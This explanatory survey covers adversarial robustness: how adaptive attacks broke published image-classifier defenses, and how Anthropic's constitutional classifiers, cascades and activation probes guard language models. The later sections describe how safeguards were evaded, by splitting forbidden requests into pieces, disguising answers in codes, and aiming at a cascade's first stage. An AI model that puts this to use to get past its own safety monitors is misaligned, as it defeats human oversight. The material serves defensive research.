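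| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

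On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, and random search does worse than all three, as expected if the gradients are sound. On the network trained with the unusual Max-Mahalanobis loss, attacks using cross-entropy almost always fail, while attacks using the DLR loss succeed on every image. A researcher who tested only with cross-entropy would have wrongly concluded that this network was robust.

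The evidence is less clear for the MNIST network, because random search did better than the gradient-based attacks, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. Square Attack, a random search, left 88.56% accuracy with at most 5,000 queries per image, while the contest's opening attack left 89.62% after computing 5,000 gradients per image (50 restarts of 100 steps). The cause may be the filters in the network's first layer, which ignore pixel values below a threshold, because an ignored pixel contributes nothing to the gradient. The result also goes against the conjecture that gradient-based attacks find nearly everything there is to find, though only by about a percentage point.

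Training on adversarial examples did not guarantee robustness. Of the nine CIFAR-10 networks with large drops in accuracy, five came from papers on variants of adversarial training, including feature scattering. Their developers had reported accuracies under attack of between 57% and 69%, well above the figure Mądry and colleagues reported, but AutoAttack reduced them to between 27% and 37%. The original method of Mądry and colleagues was more robust than all five. But Croce and Hein also found that the most robust networks in their study used variations or refinements of that method.

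### Thirteen attacks built by hand

In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, designing an attack for each. For eight of them, accuracy fell to 5% or less. Two others, one for speech recognition and one against attacks that change only a few pixels, could be fooled by changes about as large as those needed to fool an undefended model. Only three kept accuracy above 5%, and two of those used adversarial training.

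Tramèr and colleagues picked defenses that each illustrated a different idea, so their result is not a failure rate for published defenses in general, though they say they did not drop any because of its test result. Twelve of the thirteen groups of developers replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

Researchers broke some of these defenses with little more than better attack settings. One defense trained several networks together and encouraged their predictions to differ. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 0.01, but they had run PGD for only ten steps, each a tenth of ε. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack, developed after the defense appeared, then caused the model to misclassify the remaining images.

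To break other defenses, attackers needed a new objective. One detector adds random noise to an image and flags it as adversarial if the class scores change in an unusual way. PGD pushes the network toward extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector flags. Attacks that look for the smallest possible change have the opposite problem, because they stop at the border between two classes, where a little noise flips the answer. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of the ordinary one. The detector then treated the result like a real photograph, and accuracy fell to 17%. When they also averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to zero.

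Because of examples like this, they believe that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. For any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They also point to AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had run on four of the same defenses. On two of them, it succeeded only partly, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.50%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network with the same defense, smoothing out its jumps by averaging over 20,000 small random changes to the image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial inputs.

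Croce and Hein automated what they could because even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines had often tested their defenses badly, and a package with no settings to tune gives them fewer ways to go wrong. The two positions are compatible, since Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum. The choice between automated and hand-built attacks matters less for a network trained with PGD, because it has no special component for a hand-built attack to target. After years of individual entries, the best contest result on MNIST was half a point below AutoAttack's, and on CIFAR-10 AutoAttack did slightly better than Zheng.

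Tramèr and colleagues used plain adversarial training as the baseline for judging other defenses and did not attack it. Mądry is also one of the paper's four authors. Their study is strong evidence that the alternatives were failing, but the contests and the tests by Croce and Hein are stronger evidence of adversarial training's own durability.

### Adding other defenses to adversarial training

Developers often combine a new defense with adversarial training and report that the two together are stronger than either alone. Researchers who attacked these combinations mostly found that the new defense added no robustness, and sometimes that it reduced it. Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy under attack of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained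 network made it no more robust. Tramèr and colleagues tested mixup inference, which blends the input with other images and averages the predictions. Their attack cut the combination's accuracy from a reported 57% to 43.9%, barely above the baseline network's 42.5%.

An added component can weaken adversarial training by preventing the attack used in training from finding adversarial examples. The network then isn't trained on those examples and doesn't learn to classify them correctly. Training on FGSM images alone fails against PGD for much the same reason. The k-winners-take-all network whose accuracy fell to 0.16% under attack had also been adversarially trained, and its developers had reported 50.0%.

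The final table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with five other defenses published between 2018 and 2020. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at an ε of 8 or very close to it, and the surviving accuracy is the lowest that any of these researchers measured.

| Defense | Claimed | Surviving | Lowest result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.04% | Croce and Hein |
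| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | Croce and Hein |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |

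## What does adversarial training fail to protect, and does it have to be expensive?

The robustness claim that survived adaptive attack covers only small changes to each pixel, up to the limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues, whose attacks barely weakened adversarial training in 2018, noted that researchers had found the method difficult to use on ImageNet, and that training on l-infinity examples gave a network only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and it protects new images much less than training images.

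### Changes of another kind or size

The two-pixel classifier from the explanation of PGD shows why the kind of limit on the attacker's changes matters. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.1, the score for the image (0.5, 0.2) fell only from 0.4 to 0.1, and the answer stayed "positive". If the limit instead applies to the sum of the changes (the l1 norm), the attacker can spend the same total of 0.2 on one pixel. Lowering x₁ from 0.5 to 0.3 brings the score to zero, and the classifier no longer answers "positive".

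Training against l-infinity attacks also gives some protection against other attacks, but how much depends on the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained very large networks on l-infinity examples only. Their accuracy was about 14 percentage points higher under l2 attacks and 13 points higher under l1 attacks than that of the best earlier networks trained this way.

Adversarial training can also fail against changes larger than those used in training. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' digit network dropped sharply once the changes went a little beyond the 0.3 it was trained on. The thresholds in its first layer may be part of the reason, since they stop working once an attacker can push a black pixel past them. Accuracy declines more gradually on CIFAR-10, where a PGD-trained network can keep over 70% at half the usual ε and the original one kept 44% at the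 full ε.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much accuracy robust networks lose on unattacked images. It compares 186 models from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, with accuracies looked up for ordinarily trained networks. When the two networks had exactly the same design, the robust one was on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only ten networks.

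Bunzel also compares the robust networks with the best ordinary classifier of any design, which widens the CIFAR-10 gap to 12 points. This comparison is less useful for judging adversarial training because part of the gap comes from the ordinary classifier's better design.

Some of the loss in accuracy on ordinary images is avoidable. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, as of April 2026, the leading network classifies 75.22% of ordinary images correctly and 42.66% under attack. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, gets 83.08% and 41.80%. It gains almost eight points on ordinary images and loses less than one point under attack, but it requires running two networks.

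### Robust overfitting

Under PGD, the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained was more than 50 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images. With ordinary training, the same design had a gap of at most five points. Robust overfitting occurs when further training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images while robust accuracy on new images stalls or falls.

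One remedy is to test the network under attack on held-out images after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the best version. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) uses results from a benchmark that does this for every method. Averaging the network's weights over the course of training also helps, and in the benchmark it raised the accuracy of a small PGD-trained network on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%.

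The most direct remedy is more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) generated so many artificial images that, in most of their experiments, the network saw each one only once and had little chance to memorize it.

### ImageNet

ImageNet has larger photographs than CIFAR-10 and far more of them, so training with PGD takes more computation. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter trained ImageNet classifiers with a method that needs less. After 30 epochs, the networks correctly classified about half of ordinary images and 27% to 29% of images attacked at an ε of 4, the usual limit for ImageNet.

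Results have since improved a good deal. The 30 ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison average 73.12% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at an ε of 4. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a billion images. That figure is self-reported, and few others could afford to repeat the training.

Some of the progress comes from a small number of projects. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the top 24 models on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard as of February 2025. Seven of them were ConvNeXt-L, Swin-L, smaller variants of these two large networks, or models built on them. Both large networks were adversarially trained for 300 epochs on heavily varied images. The difficulty reported in 2018 was therefore not fundamental, but overcoming it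 took a lot of computation.

### Two ways to make training cheaper

In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues reduced the computation needed to run the attack by using each backward pass twice. A single pass can show how the loss changes with both the network's parameters and the image, so the developer can improve the network and strengthen the attack at the same time. The developer repeats this several times on the same batch, and each repeat takes about as much computation as an ordinary update.

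Wong and colleagues instead went back to FGSM, the one-step attack, but started it from a random point, as PGD does. Each update then needs two forward and backward passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at an ε of 8. The figures come from benchmark results that Pan reproduces and from his own experiments. The networks are small, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

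| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| "Free" | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% |
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| One step, no random start | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Free training and one-step training with random starts both come close to plain PGD training on the two CIFAR datasets, but free training falls behind on Tiny-ImageNet. RobustBench reports similar results on CIFAR-10 for the networks released with the original papers: 41.47% for free training, 43.21% for one-step training with random starts on a smaller network, and 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues. In Pan's setup, a run takes about two hours with PGD, 0.7 to 0.8 hours with the strongest of the simpler one-step methods, and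 1.05 hours with his own method.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The average for one-step training with random starts obscures how much its results vary between runs. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was more than five points, compared with less than a tenth of a point for PGD training. One-step training can suddenly lose nearly all robustness to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

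Pan trained a network with plain FGSM and tested it after every epoch with ten-step PGD. Within one epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. FGSM images still did not fool the network, so a developer who tested only with FGSM would have missed the drop.

He then repeated the training, saving the network much more often. Over the 100 batches around the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions in which the two attacks pushed the image, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM no longer pointed toward images that fooled the network, so the network was in effect training on harmless images. This is gradient masking again, and it inflates the results of other weak tests too. After the collapse, the network kept 86% accuracy under a three-step attack,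 although the ten-step attack broke it.

The collapse isn't visible in the training loss either. Pan moved the network's weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed version. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Ordinary training therefore puts almost no pressure on the weights to move back.

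*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same problem for a one-step attack other than FGSM. Random starts make it less likely but don't rule it out. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell to 0% if the single step was larger than 11 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Their solution was to run PGD on a training batch from time to time and stop as soon as accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a repair that lets training continue. The developer checks for a collapse every 20 batches and, if there is one, trains with PGD for the next 20. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. He adds this to a stronger one-step method, which collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs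 without the reset and in none of four with it.

Pan concedes that, with only four runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset also has to come at the right moment. In one run, final accuracy was 50.61% with a threshold of 8 points, but 7.94% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset one epoch later. He also saw a network collapse on the test images while its accuracy under PGD on the held-out images stayed high, so no check on the held-out images would have caught the collapse.

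### Was the cost necessary?

The amount of computation PGD training uses does not explain why its results lasted. One-step methods reach about the same robust accuracy in half the time or less, and evaluations with AutoAttack confirm their figures. Heavy computation does not guarantee robustness either, since the k-winners-take-all network that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been adversarially trained.

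Adversarial training does seem to require an attack that keeps finding images that fool the network. PGD usually does this without anyone checking, because it recomputes the gradient at every step. One-step training costs less but can stop working without any visible sign, so the developer still has to run a stronger attack such as PGD now and then to check on it. Most of the savings remain after these checks.

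### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at an ε of 8. It correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th. All of the top ten entries depend on adversarial training. Six are adversarially trained networks alone, and four combine such a network with another component or a second network.

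RobustBench accepts only defenses that AutoAttack can test reasonably well. A defense must have usable gradients, with no randomness and no optimization loop inside it. The organizers invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where accuracy under AutoAttack looks too high, and they rank each defense by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

The invitation has changed the ranking. MeanSparse, a component that removes small variations in a network's internal features, was added to the leading network. The combination scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack that approximated the component's gradient, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding, reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened to the other MeanSparse entry on this board and to the one for CIFAR-100.

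On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, other evaluations have lowered the robust accuracy AutoAttack reported for 16 entries. Five of them, which have an unusual component or combine several networks, lost between 0.4 and 11 points. The other eleven lost at most 0.13 points. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lower figures for those eleven come from their developers' own tests rather than from outside attackers. Still, it fits the earlier finding that a plain adversarially trained network offers little for an adaptive attack to exploit.

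### What data and scale added

Much of the progress since 2020 has come from training on images made by generative models. The first four networks in the table have the same basic design, and all figures are from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10.

| Year | Network | Artificial images added | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
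| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The quality of the images matters as well as their number. In 2023, researchers got better results with 50 million images from a newer generator than others had with 100 million two years earlier. Training methods also improved over these years, which accounts for some of the gain. Accuracy on ordinary images rose along with robust accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of data caused part of the earlier loss. CIFAR-100 remains much harder, even with artificial images.

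Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss on test images with a formula. For perfect artificial images it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. According to the fit, a developer with high-quality images should increase network size and dataset size at roughly the same rate, and the previous record holder had used too large a network for its data. In a test of this prediction, a network less than a third as large, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the record holder.

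With further scaling, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The exact figure is very uncertain because the best network in the study took only a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many, and a better training method could change it. Still, the forecast makes it unlikely that more computation alone will close the gap.

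Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. If the three got every other image right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Some altered images no longer showed any clear object, and others clearly showed the wrong one. Using the three members' answers and those of the language model GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the images invalid.

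An ε of 8 is therefore large enough for an attacker to change what some of these small pictures show, and no classifier should be expected to give the original answer for those. The 90% figure is only a rough estimate of human accuracy, because it comes from three colleagues and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

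## How do classifier safeguards for language models work?

A classifier safeguard adds separate models to block attacks and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas adversarial training changes the language model itself. Sharma and colleagues chose this design after trying an approach closer to adversarial training, in which they trained language models on attacks that had already succeeded. The improvement did not carry over reliably to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

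Anthropic's 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the answer as the guarded model writes it. Either can block the exchange. Both are language models that the developers fine-tuned (trained further) for this task. In the version meant for practical use, the classifiers were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

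### From written rules to training data

The training data starts from what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a list of written rules that sets out categories of forbidden and permitted content. Their published example, on chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing the most tightly restricted chemicals, and permits content about school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products. Their example for general readers is a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

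The permitted list also includes harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as fraud and hacking, because these classifiers target only chemical harms and other safeguards must cover the rest. Some permitted topics, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up farm production, share vocabulary with forbidden ones. Including them presumably keeps the classifier from reacting to single words.

A language model then turns the rules into examples. This "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trained to answer requests without training it to refuse harmful ones, writes queries for every category, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals, since a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful.

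The developers then augment the data by rewriting these texts while keeping their meaning. They translate them, paraphrase them, vary the standing instructions given to the chatbot and apply known jailbreak techniques, often several at once. In their experiments, adding more kinds of rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust. Finally, they add a pool of benign text, which came from contractors and not from Anthropic's users.

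Sharma and colleagues found that adding harmless examples generated from the permitted categories to a classifier's training data improved robustness by over 40%. The classifiers trained with and without these examples had the same pool of benign text. For each classifier, they chose the threshold, the score above which it blocks, that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point. The harmless examples help because a classifier that often mistakes harmless chemistry for weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within such a limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

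Classifiers did best when the developers built them from a model trained only to predict text. Classifiers built from a model already trained as a well-behaved assistant did worse, probably because that model had learned a broader idea of harm than the constitution's. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as forbidden, when the constitution forbids only some.

### Automated red teaming and the inner loop of adversarial training

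Augmentation applies known tricks to the training texts. In automated red teaming, a language model attacks a guarded system. Sharma and colleagues give a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and have it outline a whole conversation, then write out each stage. Other models judge whether the system refused and whether its answer was harmful. The developers keep successful attacks as examples for later attempts and can add them to the training data.

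This resembles the inner loop of adversarial training, and in both cases poor attacks make poor training data. FGSM attacks were too weak, while many of the automated jailbreaks no longer got an answer to the original forbidden question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore keep an attack only if the answer it extracts overlaps sufficiently with the answer a helpful-only model gives when asked the original question directly.

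PGD training needs no such check because the developer can assume that an image altered within ε keeps its label. There is no comparable formal limit on changes to prompts. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The right label for an image depends on the image, so replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, and researchers needed a limit on changes to rule it out. But a language model should never give certain answers, whatever the prompt, so any prompt can serve as an attack.

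Without that set, the inner problem of adversarial training has no counterpart. Searching for attacks is also harder because text consists of discrete symbols, whereas pixel values are nearly continuous. Rando and colleagues describe current gradient-guided searches over prompts as close to random search, and when they wrote, people still found better jailbreaks than automated methods did. A low loss on the collected attacks therefore shows that the classifier handles those attacks and possibly similar ones, but it doesn't support even the qualified guarantee that Mądry and colleagues hoped for.

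Automated red teaming also contributes much less to training than PGD, which alters every training image. Automated jailbreaks and the harmless queries that balance them generally make up less than 2% of the classifiers' training examples. The 2025 version with the published compute and refusal figures used neither. Sharma and colleagues left both out because the balancing queries were too similar to the forbidden categories and added noise. Most of the training data came from the written rules and a fixed set of rewritings, so the method is closer to training on varied random changes than on the worst change an attacker can find.

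### The streaming output classifier

The input classifier gives its verdict by predicting the next word, as a language model does. The developers put the prompt into a template that describes the task and ends just before the verdict, and the classifier supplies the word that follows. They also trained it to block prompts that try to set up a code with the guarded model, because the output classifier can't interpret an answer in a code it hasn't been given.

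The output classifier has a harder constraint. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and nobody can take back text that a user has already read. The classifier therefore has to estimate after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Sharma and colleagues added a small output layer, called a value head, that produces this estimate, and trained the classifier with the loss

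L = λ · L_NTP + Σ over s from 1 to T of L_BCE(y, p_s).

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. p_s is the classifier's estimate, after the first s tokens, of the probability that the whole answer is harmful. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, equals −log(p_s) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_s) for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. It is a regularizer, a term that limits how closely the model fits its training examples, and λ sets its weight.

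Two natural definitions of p_s are the value head's current score and its highest score so far. The second matches how the system behaves in use, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. Suppose the scores at the first four tokens of a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops at the third token, so the lower fourth score makes no difference. If training uses the current scores, the four cross-entropy terms add up to 1.89. If it uses the highest score so far, the fourth estimate becomes 0.7 and the sum rises to 2.74, so training penalizes the mistake more.

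Using the highest score from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient. Sharma and colleagues start with the current score and gradually blend in the highest score, using only the highest score from three quarters of the way through training.

A streaming classifier can block an answer after the user has already seen harmful text. To measure this, Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold, then had a language model judge the text up to that point. In a test with 10,000 automated jailbreak attempts, the model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful.

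Both classifiers were more accurate when they classified text by predicting a word, as the input classifier does, than when they used a value head. The developers still used a value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Splitting the work between two classifiers left a gap, because neither read the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited this gap. In the first, an attacker could break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and have the guarded model assemble them. In the second, an attacker could get the model to disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that only someone who had read the prompt could understand it.

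Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt alone, as before. Then, while the guarded model writes its answer, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. This makes disguised answers easier to recognize. It also helps with requests split into pieces, because the guarded model often puts the pieces together in its answer. The system stores its computations on the prompt so it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch.

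Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied their input classifier to whole exchanges, which required no new training method. Red teamers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per query. But the safeguard used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers instead of a smaller one.

### The two-stage cascade

Almost all conversations are harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on every one wastes most of the computation. In a cascade, a lighter classifier reads all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the compute-intensive one. A false alarm from the lighter classifier doesn't annoy the user, because it leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the threshold for flagging an exchange can be low.

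Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost of a cascade as

C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, C₂ that of the expensive one, and f the share of harmless traffic that the cheap classifier passes on. They count only harmless traffic because harmful requests are too rare to affect the cost.

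In the first cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking C₂ as 1, the average compute is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from a newer, better optimized second classifier, which by itself used three times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives with rounded figures.

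A cascade also gives attackers a new target, because a prompt that scores low on the first classifier never reaches the second, more compute-intensive one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a first stage that performs slightly worse on ordinary data could therefore give an attacker a large advantage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, but this is weaker evidence about attacks designed to get past the first stage.

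### A probe on the model's activations

Since the cheap classifier accounted for most of the cascade's cost, the next step was to replace it with something cheaper. A language model produces large sets of intermediate values, called activations, for every token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = w · a_t + b.

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The score z_t is a logit, which a standard function converts into a probability of harm. A logit of zero means 50%, and higher values mean that harm is more likely. The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model,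 with four billion parameters, takes about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to the usual way of training a probe, one of which is logit smoothing, or averaging the scores over the latest 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −3, the average is about −2.3, so the isolated spike doesn't trigger an alarm. In deployment they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

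The other change concerns how much each token counts in training. The training label covers the whole exchange, and an exchange that ends harmfully may begin with several innocent sentences. Another exchange may begin with the same sentences and stay harmless. If every position counts equally, the loss pushes the probe toward a probability of 50% for this shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. The softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving most of the weight to the positions with the highest scores:

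L = Σ w_t · L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ).

The smoothed score is z̄_t, the function σ turns it into a probability, and both sums run over all scored positions. The constant τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it to 1.

In an exchange with three scored positions and smoothed scores of −4, −3 and 4, the last position gets 99.9% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average over the three positions.

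| True label | Plain average | Softmax-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.36 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.36 | 4.01 |

Suppose the probe gives low scores early in an exchange and a high score later. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is close to zero, because the high score came at the right moment and the earlier low scores are not penalized. The same scores produce a large loss if the exchange is harmless. This suits the system, since one false alarm during an answer can cut off the rest of it.

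Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming. The probe nearly matched the separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and did better than one about a third that size. It performed best with both changes and did worse when it used fewer layers. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

This was a static test, since nobody had designed the attacks against the probe. It is still unclear whether probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues that they are, because an attacker can manipulate a model's answer much more easily than its internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues were more cautious about their own earlier probes, noting that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, in part because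 a probe belongs to the model that the attacker is manipulating. Red teamers later attacked the complete 2026 system, but that doesn't show how the probe would do without the classifier behind it.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the 2026 system, the probe scores every exchange while the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the final score is

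z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. The probe's score still counts after escalation, so an attacker who fools only the classifier may still be blocked.

Averaging two scores helps most when the two make different mistakes. On the stored jailbreaks, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely on how to rank exchanges than two separate classifiers did. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier together let through fewer attacks than either alone. That gain may be slightly overstated, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the weights for these comparisons on the same data they used to measure the result, but they found that equal weights worked almost as well.

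McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues had already used a cascade with a probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), sending the cases where the probe was least certain to a larger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that deferring about 8% of cases in this way lowered the error rate, though with wide error bars.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic. If its own cost is close to zero and C₂ is again 1, the average cost per exchange is

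C = 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055.

The cascade thus uses 5.5% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything. The earlier cascade used 43.3%, so replacing its first classifier with the probe cut compute by a factor of nearly 8, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

### What the safeguards cost in computation

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. They based this on Anthropic's public prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, in which prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. The input classifier therefore read about 97% of the text, and most of the overhead came from reading prompts.

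The 2026 figures use a different baseline. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare each new system with their own version of the previous safeguard, and they set that version's compute use at 100.

| System | Classifier cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
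| Probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

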